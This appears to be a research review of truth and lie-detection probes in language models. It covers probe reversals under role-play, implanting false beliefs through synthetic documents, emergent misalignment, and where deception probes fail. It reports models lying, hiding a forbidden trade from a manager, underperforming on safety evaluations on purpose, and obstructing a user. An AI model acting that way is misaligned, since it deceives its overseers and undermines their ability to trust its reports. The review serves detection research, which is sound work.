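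## How truth readings change with conversation, role-play and training

A belief about the world should change when new evidence arrives and otherwise stay as it is. Sound can't travel through a vacuum whether or not a model is playing a character, so a probe that reads the model's belief about this should give the same score in both cases.

A probe's truth score for a claim should sometimes change with context. For example, the claim that the children are wet should score higher after the sentence "Four children are playing in some water". *Truth-value judgment in language models* distinguishes two ways this could work. The model could treat whatever the text asserts as true, or the effect could depend on whether the model itself rates the earlier sentence as true. If a probe tracks what the text asserts, its readings will change with context even when what the model learned in training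 stays the same.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested Gemma 3 27B, a Google chat model, on yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They gave Gemma each question once with "Yes" and once with "No", and trained a logistic regression probe on the activation at the answer word to predict whether the answer was correct. To prevent the probe from succeeding by detecting the word alone, they had a language model rewrite each question so that the opposite answer was correct, which made "Yes" and "No" right equally often.

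To summarize the readings for a set of questions, they used a margin score:

margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(wrong answer)]

If the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are −2 and −1, it subtracts 1. A negative margin means that, on the whole, the probe scores wrong answers higher than correct ones. Lowering both scores equally doesn't change the margin.

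In the simplest test, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The script has Gemma agree and answer two questions wrongly. By the end of this exchange, the probe scored wrong answers to new questions above correct ones. A probe for ethical judgements also reversed. So did the model's own answers, with accuracy on general facts falling from 99% to 12%.

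Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the situation called for. In ordinary prompts that is also the correct answer, so the labels were again confounded. They therefore trained a new probe on questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, always labelled with the real answer. The resulting direction for factual truth stayed accurate when the instruction reversed the model's behavior, and they used it in the main experiments.

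### Conversations that reverse the reading

The new probe still failed in two longer conversations. In one, a published exchange with a different model, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed both to Gemma as if Gemma had written the replies, then asked it general questions and questions about each conversation's topic.

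The margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic, it became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own accuracy followed a similar pattern:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not reported |
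| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | 0% |

The readings reversed on the same topics as the answers, so the new probe may still have been following the expected answer. Training a probe on opposite day makes it ignore one explicit instruction, but a long role-play can change the expected answer without any instruction. The labels for the consciousness questions also treat a disputed matter as settled, though the reading reversed on the less ambiguous chakras questions as well.

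It made little difference who had written the replies. When the researchers held a similar conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, the reading reversed in much the same way. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the reading flipped back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. In the chakras conversation, adding one exchange in which the model criticizes its earlier replies moved the reading much of the way back towards the correct answers.

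Fiction had much less effect when the conversation presented it as fiction. After Gemma apparently wrote a story about a civilisation inside the sun at the user's request, its readings hardly changed. A story about a conscious model named Gemma changed them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model adapts its representations to the role it is playing, and doubt that its underlying beliefs change.

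The reversal appeared at nearly every layer where the probe was reliable on general facts. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. Probes trained with contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, were even less robust. Many were at least 90% accurate on general facts in an empty prompt but worse than chance on them after a conversation.

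A conversation could also reverse the effect of steering. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicted whether the right answer was "Yes". Adding this direction made Gemma answer "Yes" more often to questions about chakras in an empty prompt, but "No" more often after the chakras conversation. After the consciousness conversation, steering had much the same effect as in an empty prompt, so a steering vector that works in one long conversation may not work in another. As the researchers acknowledge, this direction comes from a different token from the main probes, so the experiment doesn't test whether the reversed readings cause the reversed answers.

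### Playing Charles Darwin

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) found much smaller changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Athenian chronicler. For each character, they collected 120 claims that are false today but that the character would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They compared these with claims on similar topics that are also false but that the character would have rejected.

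With only a system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. The researchers also tried putting up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 300 replies in character. Character training is a more thorough method that starts from a written description of the character's voice and worldview. It first trains the model to prefer replies that fit the description, and then to describe itself as the character.

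To compare different versions of the model, Sturgeon and colleagues put probe scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

Typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1. The lift is the change in this score after training. For example, if the average reading is −4 for false statements and 6 for true ones, a claim whose reading rises from −0.2 to 0.3 has a score that rises from 0.38 to 0.43, a lift of 0.05.

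Fine-tuning on a character's replies produced a lift of 0.05. The outdated beliefs ended at 0.43, below the midpoint, while claims that the character would have accepted and that are still true today scored 0.86. Before any role-play, the outdated beliefs and the matched claims scored about the same, so the relatively high starting point had little to do with what people used to believe.

Role-play did affect the two kinds of false claim differently. Under every method, the claims that the character would have believed kept higher scores than the matched claims. But biographical facts about other characters produced about three-quarters of this effect in Llama, so it wasn't entirely specific to the character there. Those facts produced none of the effect in the smaller Qwen model.

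### Emergent misalignment and character training

The reading moved most in a comparison that used a model trained on bad medical advice instead of historical characters. Betley and others found in 2025 that training a model on narrowly harmful material, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, and 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were then misaligned. They then measured the lift on false claims about many subjects.

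They also tested whether each model would stand by a false claim. They presented the claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and counted how often the model defended the claim. In a separate test, they asked the model a question whose answer depended on the claim.

| Training | Lift | Claims defended | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
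| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The three lifts aren't directly comparable. The first two concern outdated beliefs, whereas the third, 0.28, concerns claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. For ordinary facts, such as national capitals, the misaligned model's lift was only 0.01. Emergent misalignment seems to have changed how the model represents certain loaded subjects, with little effect on how it represents ordinary facts.

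The 0.124 figure is also the least reliable of the three. It comes from layer 30, in a part of the network where Sturgeon and colleagues report that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on statements in chat format. They also describe the figure in one place as a lift and in another as the difference between the shifts for believed and rejected claims. At layer 56, where the probe also works on chat format, that difference was 0.201 after character training and close to zero after fine-tuning on replies.

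The misaligned model may simply have become less likely to back down from any claim, since it often defended false claims in every category, including plain factual ones whose readings had barely moved. The character-trained models were more selective. They defended 62% of the character's beliefs but only 13.5% of the matched claims, and they denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. Character training is therefore better evidence that training in a role can change more than a model's way of speaking, even though its lift was smaller.

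### Facts implanted by training

Researchers can also try to change a belief deliberately. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making Llama 3.3 70B believe a false fact, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F:

- a system prompt, the most convincing of 20 versions;
- a direct edit to the weights that store the fact;
- fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the fact were true, mixed with ordinary web text.

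They defined belief depth by three tests, which overlap with philosophical criteria for belief. A deeply held belief should affect related tasks, hold up when challenged, and be represented inside the model in a similar way to genuine knowledge. In the cake example, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, then had another model argue with it about the temperature.

Prompting and training on synthetic documents both changed the model's answers in related tasks, while direct editing did poorly throughout. Only the synthetic documents produced beliefs that usually survived a challenge, even when the researchers told the model that someone had just trained it on something false. Longer reasoning didn't help a second model, Qwen3-32B, reject its implanted beliefs either.

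The documents worked less well for obvious falsehoods. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

Prompting looked as successful as the documents on a standard truth probe. Both generally made the probe score the false fact as true and the real fact as false, except for the most obvious falsehoods. But prompted models often gave up the false fact when challenged, so they lacked the robustness that Slocum and colleagues expect of a belief, even though the probe's reading had reversed.

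A stricter probe could tell most implanted facts from real ones. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama-3.1-8B, added 20 subjects they had left alone, and trained a probe to separate true from false across all but one of the 60 subjects. They then tested it on the remaining subject. For facts implanted with documents, the results depended on plausibility:

| Kind of false fact | Example | Facts the probe missed |
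|---|---|---|
| Obviously false | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | none |
| Subtly false | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | none |
| Event before the model's training data ends | A golfer rejected a move to a rival tour in 2022 | 3 of 5 |
| Event after the data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | all |

Detecting a fact this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on how normal a statement looked. True implanted facts were included to keep the probe from simply detecting synthetic training, but they may not have removed every such clue.

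Sutradhar and Roger (*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, 2026) tried to get the same depth of belief from a prompt. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, to teach the model to accept whatever the tag contained. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new false facts in 86% of simple tests without mentioning the tag, compared with 9% for the original model.

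They translated middle-layer activations into words and counted terms such as "false" and "mistaken". These terms appeared often when the original model processed a false fact from the tag, but rarely when the trained model did. However, the trained model gave up its new beliefs under pressure more easily than models trained on documents about a single fact. So an internal reading can suggest that a model accepts a claim even when its behavior under challenge shows that the acceptance is shallow, as with Slocum and colleagues' prompts.

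### Why the studies seem to disagree

Lampinen and colleagues found that role-play could reverse a truth reading, and Sturgeon and colleagues found that it barely moved one. Their experiments differ in several ways:

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Token | "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply | last token of a statement in the user's message |
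| Context | conversation in which the model takes a position on the topic | instructions, examples or training to play a character |
| Questions | about the topic of the conversation | about beliefs common in the character's time |

The choice of model can't be the whole explanation, because Slocum and colleagues reversed readings with a prompt in the same Llama model that Sturgeon and colleagues used.

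The last token may matter less than it seems. Poulis and colleagues found that replacing the colon at the end of a prompt with a full stop barely changed the truth direction. A cue that an answer was due did change it when combined with the question "Is the following correct?" Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they also put their statements in the model's reply, although the effect of the cue might suggest that readings would differ between a user's statement and a model's reply.

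The most likely remaining explanation is the context. Slocum and colleagues' prompts contain arguments for the claim that the probe then scores, and the chakras conversation has the model endorse such claims at length. By contrast, a prompt can describe Darwin's era and manner without mentioning the aether. The weak effect of stories also fits this explanation, if the probe's reading depends on whether the context presents a claim as real.

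Running both methods on one model would show whether the token or the context explains the difference. Researchers could put each claim in two contexts: a prompt that describes a character without mentioning the claim, and a conversation in which the character has defended it. In each context, they would take readings at the last token of the claim in a user's message and at the "Yes" or "No" in the model's reply, using a separate probe for each position, trained on ordinary prompts. If the token explains the difference, readings should reverse at the reply in both contexts. If the context explains it, they should reverse at both tokens, but only after the conversation.

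Each context would need both true and false answers, or a probe could detect the context instead of truth. Von Klinski and colleagues built such a control for lie detection by placing a truthful answer and a character's false answer under the same character prompt.

### Three readings of a changed score

That experiment might show when the reading changes, but not what the change means. One possibility is that the model's belief has changed. A prompt doesn't change the weights, so any belief it creates should disappear when a new conversation begins. Training can make a lasting change, and the best candidates for changed beliefs are the facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted by training models on documents, since the models reasoned from those facts and defended them.

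Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found that a truth probe can pick up differences between models that give the same false answer. They trained copies of Qwen3.6-27B to assert false versions of 12 recent facts, then measured how strongly the probe still favored the true version:

surviving belief = (average score of true statements − average score of false statements) / standard deviation on unrelated prompts

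The higher the probe's reading of the surviving belief, the more misaligned the model became on unrelated questions. The correlation was 0.96, with a fact about Pluto as the one exception. For 11 of the 12 facts, misalignment was lower when the training answers came from a model immersed in a detailed world where the false fact was true than when they came from a model told to assert it. The probe was therefore measuring something with consequences beyond the answer itself. The study can't show that the surviving belief caused the misalignment, because it covered only 12 facts and its training texts differed in wording as well as believability.

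Behavioral tests can overstate how deeply a model holds a belief. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach Llama 3.3 70B that reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, is acceptable. The model endorsed this view in related tasks and when challenged. Jose and Stastny expected the belief to stop later training in reward hacking from causing wider misalignment, as an instruction to the same effect did when they included it in the training prompts. But the models taught with documents became more misaligned than models given neither the documents nor the instruction. The documents could link reward hacking to new ethical views, but they didn't break its existing link with misalignment.

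Another possibility is that the model represents what a character believes. This is the natural interpretation of the scripted argument, where the reading switched sides when the speaker changed. Models can keep a character's belief separate from the facts. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", then asked about the cup's color.

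Patching activations between prompts showed that one small group of directions holds a color, which can be either the real one or the one a character believes is real. Other directions, active where the model is about to answer, determine which of the two it reports. A probe on the first group would therefore show "blue" without showing whether that was the character's belief or the real color. The evidence comes from simple sentences about colors and materials in models with about 7 billion parameters, so a long role-play might work differently.

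The third possibility is that the direction has changed its meaning, and the model might still represent the truth along another direction that the old probe doesn't read. Opposite day is an example, because retraining the probe recovered the real answers. Similarly, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered truths that a probe trained only on allies had reversed. Lampinen and colleagues' training data contained opposite day but no conversations like those in their main tests, so a probe trained on several role-plays might do better on a new role-play.

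Training can also rotate a truth direction. In Llama, the truth probes for the original and misaligned models had a cosine similarity of 0.58. But rotation can't explain the lift on claims denying historical atrocities, because the original probe gave a larger lift (0.48) than the retrained probe (0.29).

The effect of character training is harder to interpret. The probe retrained after it had a cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original. The difference between believed and rejected claims was 0.201 with the retrained probe but 0.04 with the original one. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the original direction but recalculated which scores counted as 0 and 1, the difference rose to 0.39. The difference had the same sign each time, but its size depended almost entirely on the choice of scale.

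The possibilities can also combine, and a reading that follows a character's belief looks just like one that follows the expected answer as long as the character is honest. A lying character would separate them. Take the false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth:

| Character | Is the claim true? | Does the character believe it? | Does the role call for saying it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, speaking honestly | no | yes | yes |
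| A modern astronomer who is lying | no | no | yes |
| Aristotle, lying | no | yes | no |

A probe that follows the facts should score the claim as false in all three cases. One that follows the character's belief should score it as true for both versions of Aristotle, and one that follows the expected answer should score it as true for the honest Aristotle and the lying astronomer.

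## Detecting lies with linear probes

The main practical use of reading a model's beliefs is to notice when it asserts something it represents as false. Several linear probes do this well on the kinds of lie they were designed for, but it is often unclear what they detect.

### Four possible targets

A lie detector might respond to a false statement, a statement the model disbelieves, an intention to deceive or an instruction to deceive. These often occur together, but they can come apart:

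| Case | False? | Disbelieved? | Meant to deceive? | Told to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model repeats a myth it learned as fact | yes | no | no | no |
| A model hides a mistake behind a true but misleading answer | no | no | yes | no |
| A model plays a liar in a story the user requested | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A model ignores an instruction to lie | no | no | no | yes |
| A model conceals a forbidden trade from its manager | yes | yes | yes | no |

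Most work on lie detection tries to detect statements that the model disbelieves. Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and others released in 2025, defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false. It takes the model's belief to be what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a statement the model believes to be false can still be true. For example, a model that wrongly believed Sydney was Australia's capital would be lying if it said the capital was Canberra.

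Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, are more concerned with intention, because a model that deceives strategically might also undermine the tests meant to catch it. They consider detecting known falsehoods as a substitute, since it is easier to get models to say false things than to deceive strategically. But even a perfect detector of known falsehoods would miss the misleading true answer in the table.

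### Training on instructions to lie

The best-known deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and others. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, then inserted the same factual statement as its reply in both cases. They trained a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text might end at "The blue whale is the", before "largest" or "smallest". They trained a second version on role-play scenarios in which a character has an incentive to lie.

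In the first version, both examples in a pair contain the same statement and are labeled only by the instruction, so the probe can't use the statement's truth to tell them apart. The method still worked on lies that nobody had asked for. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC above 0.96 on tests such as insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. In the insider-trading test, a model acting as a trading bot can break company policy by using a tip, and its manager later asks whether it had inside information.

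Using a probe as an alarm also requires a threshold, which researchers often set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the code released with the 2025 probe had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of each answer's average. Correcting this reduced the share of role-play lies the probe caught from 96% to 73.2%. If one answer in a thousand were a lie, then out of 100,000 answers the corrected probe would catch about 73 of the 100 lies but also flag 999 honest answers, so only about 7% of its alarms would be real.

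A small change in the permitted rate of false alarms can also greatly change how many cases a probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified work had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. *AgentDecept* replayed the records of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read GLM's activations. GLM had no access to Gemini's internal state, so the probe must have detected signs of falsification in the records.

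### Different lies, different probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out which choices in building a probe matter most. The choice of honest and dishonest instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC. The layer explained 2.7%, the set of facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. These shares depend partly on how much each choice was varied, and the researchers compared only three layers in Gemma.

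They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The standard instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe averaged 0.721, and choosing the best deception type for each dataset gave an average of 0.797. The largest gain was on questions from the MASK benchmark about facts the model knows, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697.

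Picking the best of 16 probes after seeing the results will raise the average even if the differences are due to chance. So Natarajan and colleagues also picked the best probe on half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. When they generated new lies of each type, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types, but was among the best three for only 8. Matching a probe to the type of lie seems to help, although the names of the types only roughly describe what the probes detect.

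Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. But one of their examples suggests that the standard probe sometimes detects a departure from what the role calls for. They told the model to protect Boeing's reputation as its spokesperson, then asked about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful reply as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies classified it correctly. Similarly, in the ally and rival game in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe followed the expected answer.

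Lies that a model tells without instructions may be better training data for probes than lies it is instructed to tell. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B with spontaneous lies, which it told when a scenario only gave it an incentive. Probes trained on the spontaneous lies had an AUROC of 0.999 on the instructed ones, while probes trained on the instructed lies had an AUROC of at most 0.918 on the spontaneous ones.

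Part of this gap arises because spontaneous lies are harder to detect, even for a probe trained on them (0.981). Luikham also reports balanced accuracy, which averages a probe's accuracy on lies and on honest answers. On instructed lies, probes trained on spontaneous lies were 98% as accurate as probes trained on instructed lies. The reverse figure was 96%, so the asymmetry is small by this measure. The asymmetry was much larger when a probe had to identify the type of lie. Probes trained on instructed lies recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

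Steering mostly showed the opposite pattern. In the scenarios that only gave an incentive, adding the direction from instructed fabrications raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, compared with 46 for the direction from spontaneous fabrications. For omissions, the spontaneous direction worked somewhat better. Luikham got the best steering directions from the last token of the prompt, although a probe on that token could barely predict whether a spontaneous lie would follow (0.604).

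### False answers in character

Probes trained on instructions to lie may have particular trouble with role-play, where the prompt may call for false statements. Von Klinski and colleagues collected 8,916 answers from three models, answering either as an ordinary assistant or as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it.

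In their first test, true answers follow the ordinary prompt and false ones follow the character's prompt. In the second, the control mentioned earlier, both follow the character's prompt. In three more tests, truth conflicts with something a probe might confuse with it: how likely the answer is, what a character believes, or whether the answer follows instructions. In the instruction test, for instance, one prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The reply "(13)" is correct but uses the wrong brackets, while "[11]" is incorrect but uses the right ones.

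The table gives AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Character's belief | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with an incentive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
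| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Almost every earlier probe failed to distinguish truth from following instructions. The only one that scored above 0.5 on that test had an AUROC of 0.196 with separate prompts, so its scores seem to have been reversed in general.

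Von Klinski and colleagues trained the new probe on true and false facts, negated facts, and yes/no questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. They built this training data to separate truth from both likelihood and following instructions, so the probe's perfect scores for those two are unsurprising. The role-play results are more informative, since the training data contained no characters. The new probe scored 0.900 or above in both role-play tests on all three models.

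This is good evidence that a linear probe can read ordinary facts while a model is in character. It covers only single replies, though, not the long conversations that reversed truth readings in Lampinen and colleagues' work. Other confounds probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three additional tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

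### When true and false denials use the same words

In a harder case from Liars' Bench, the model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe had an AUROC of only 0.12 on these false denials in Llama-3.3-70B.

A probe that could draw curved boundaries might do better. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared logistic regression with a quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of an activation's entries. The table shows their AUROCs on activations from about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The last column is for a probe trained on half of the same dataset, using activations after a question about whether the last response was deceptive.

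| Lies about | Logistic | Quadratic | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being human or an AI | 0.84 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Knowing the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Answers to hazardous questions | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Knowing hazardous answers | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The quadratic probe was worse on average in Mistral but somewhat better in Gemma-2-27B. Moustafa and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features only in Gemma and found no consistent gain over ordinary activations. They trained on just 1,000 examples, so a nonlinear probe might do better with more data. They also trained separate probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. No type of lie was the best training data for every dataset, and a mixture of all three was never the best.

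They suggest that the model represents an outright fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. But the probe may be responding only to the wording. In Llama, 125 of the 139 lies about knowing hazardous answers are denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. A probe that treated denials as honest would score far below chance. For the same reason, the 0.95 in the last column could come largely from recognising denials.

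Al Zami and colleagues controlled for this by testing two kinds of direction on 78 lies and 112 honest answers that all read "I do not know the answer."

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had two small Llama models answer questions as eight deceptive characters (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a whistleblower), and an ordinary assistant. They averaged the activations for each character and found the three directions along which these averages varied most. They then trained probes using only each activation's position along those directions. With so few inputs, a probe has less room to learn the quirks of one dataset. The probes transferred better between datasets in most cases, although some did worse on the dataset they were trained on.

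Al Zami and colleagues tested larger models and added characters who deny things they know. In three of four models, the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest characters ranked lies better than probes trained on a single dataset. But on identically worded denials in Llama, it did no better than random directions could. Its success on other denials seems to come mainly from their wording.

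The second direction is for knowledge. It is the difference between the model's average activations on 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same denial appended to each. This direction separated false denials from honest ones in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. A text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so they differ in more than whether the model knows the answer. With a matched set of questions, the classifier was still right 86% of the time, and a direction built from that set met all the criteria set in advance.

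Better ranking still didn't make the detectors useful for flagging lies. With thresholds set to flag 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors caught even half of the lies in any model.

### Knowing that a model is lying

Any of these scores could be wrong if the labels are wrong, and researchers can't label a statement as a lie without knowing what the model believed when it made the statement. A prompt meant to produce a lie might change the model's belief instead. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was a different model, Qwen, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. With MASK's prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always identified itself correctly once they told it to stop role-playing. Gemini may have believed it was Qwen in the first case and treated the MASK scenarios as fiction. It isn't clear that the model was trying to deceive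 anyone in either case.

Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice might have learned to do so without representing those answers as false. A single reply is also easy to misread. When Gemma 3 27B was told to answer a hazardous question with one letter, it often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to obstruct the user.

The answer key can be wrong too. Cooney and colleagues used a language model to check Llama's answers to the hazardous questions in Liars' Bench. It disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest. If each disagreement meant that the label was the wrong way round, even a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only

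1 − (0.34 + 0.13)/2 ≈ 0.77

The real effect may be smaller, because a model can lie by saying something it doesn't believe, even when its belief and the answer key are both wrong.

To get clearer cases of lying, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One kind of model treats the user as a woman, for instance when choosing French word endings, but denies knowing the user's gender. The researchers kept only replies in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hidden information. They also checked that the models used this information in new tasks. The gender models did so 60% of the time in one version of Qwen and 78% in another.

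The Goldowsky-Dill method had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies that Qwen told because of a prompt, but 0.52, barely above chance, on lies it was trained to tell. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that no longer suited the new data. A probe that reads the answer to "did you lie in the last message?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

The two probes seem to fail for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues produced the gender lies with a prompt instead of training, the follow-up probe reached 0.85, but the Goldowsky-Dill probe was still at chance. Training therefore seems to explain the follow-up probe's decline, whereas the Goldowsky-Dill probe can't detect this kind of lie even without training. More encouragingly, across 31 models, both probes tended to detect prompted lies better in the more capable ones.

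These tests can include only lies that researchers can detect some other way, so they may leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. Selecting models by their written reasoning also favours detectors that read that reasoning. A language model that read it had the highest balanced accuracy on the trained lies, at 0.82.

Hollinsworth and colleagues instead established a model's belief by asking a question without any pressure. In their test:

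1. They asked a multiple-choice question ten times and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time.
2. They added a hint, in the form of an answer key, that pushed the model towards a different answer.
3. They sampled up to 16 replies to find one that kept the original answer and one that changed it, and removed the model's reasoning from both.
4. They asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", inserted "Yes" or "No" as the reply, and subtracted one probe score from the other.

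The training data consisted of about 153,000 conversations in which the falsehoods mostly contradicted something stated earlier. In this test, the probes had to detect a departure from an answer the model had given only in other conversations. The best probes had a nearly perfect AUROC in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters. This is some of the strongest evidence that a probe trained mostly on contradictions within a conversation can also detect departures from what a model would otherwise say.

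Those probes weren't linear, however. One was a small transformer that read several layers and tokens together, and it consistently beat a group of linear probes. In the larger Qwen models, the model's own probability of admitting the influence worked about as well as the probe, so on this test the probe added little to asking the model directly.

It is also unclear whether the changed answers were lies. An answer key is evidence, so the model might have come to believe it, as Gemini may have believed that it was Qwen. The probe would then be detecting that the key had influenced the answer, not that the model disbelieved the answer. If the changed answer was the one in the key, a probe could succeed by detecting the match. One could test for this by also using keys the model has good reason to distrust and including cases where the key agrees with the model's original answer.
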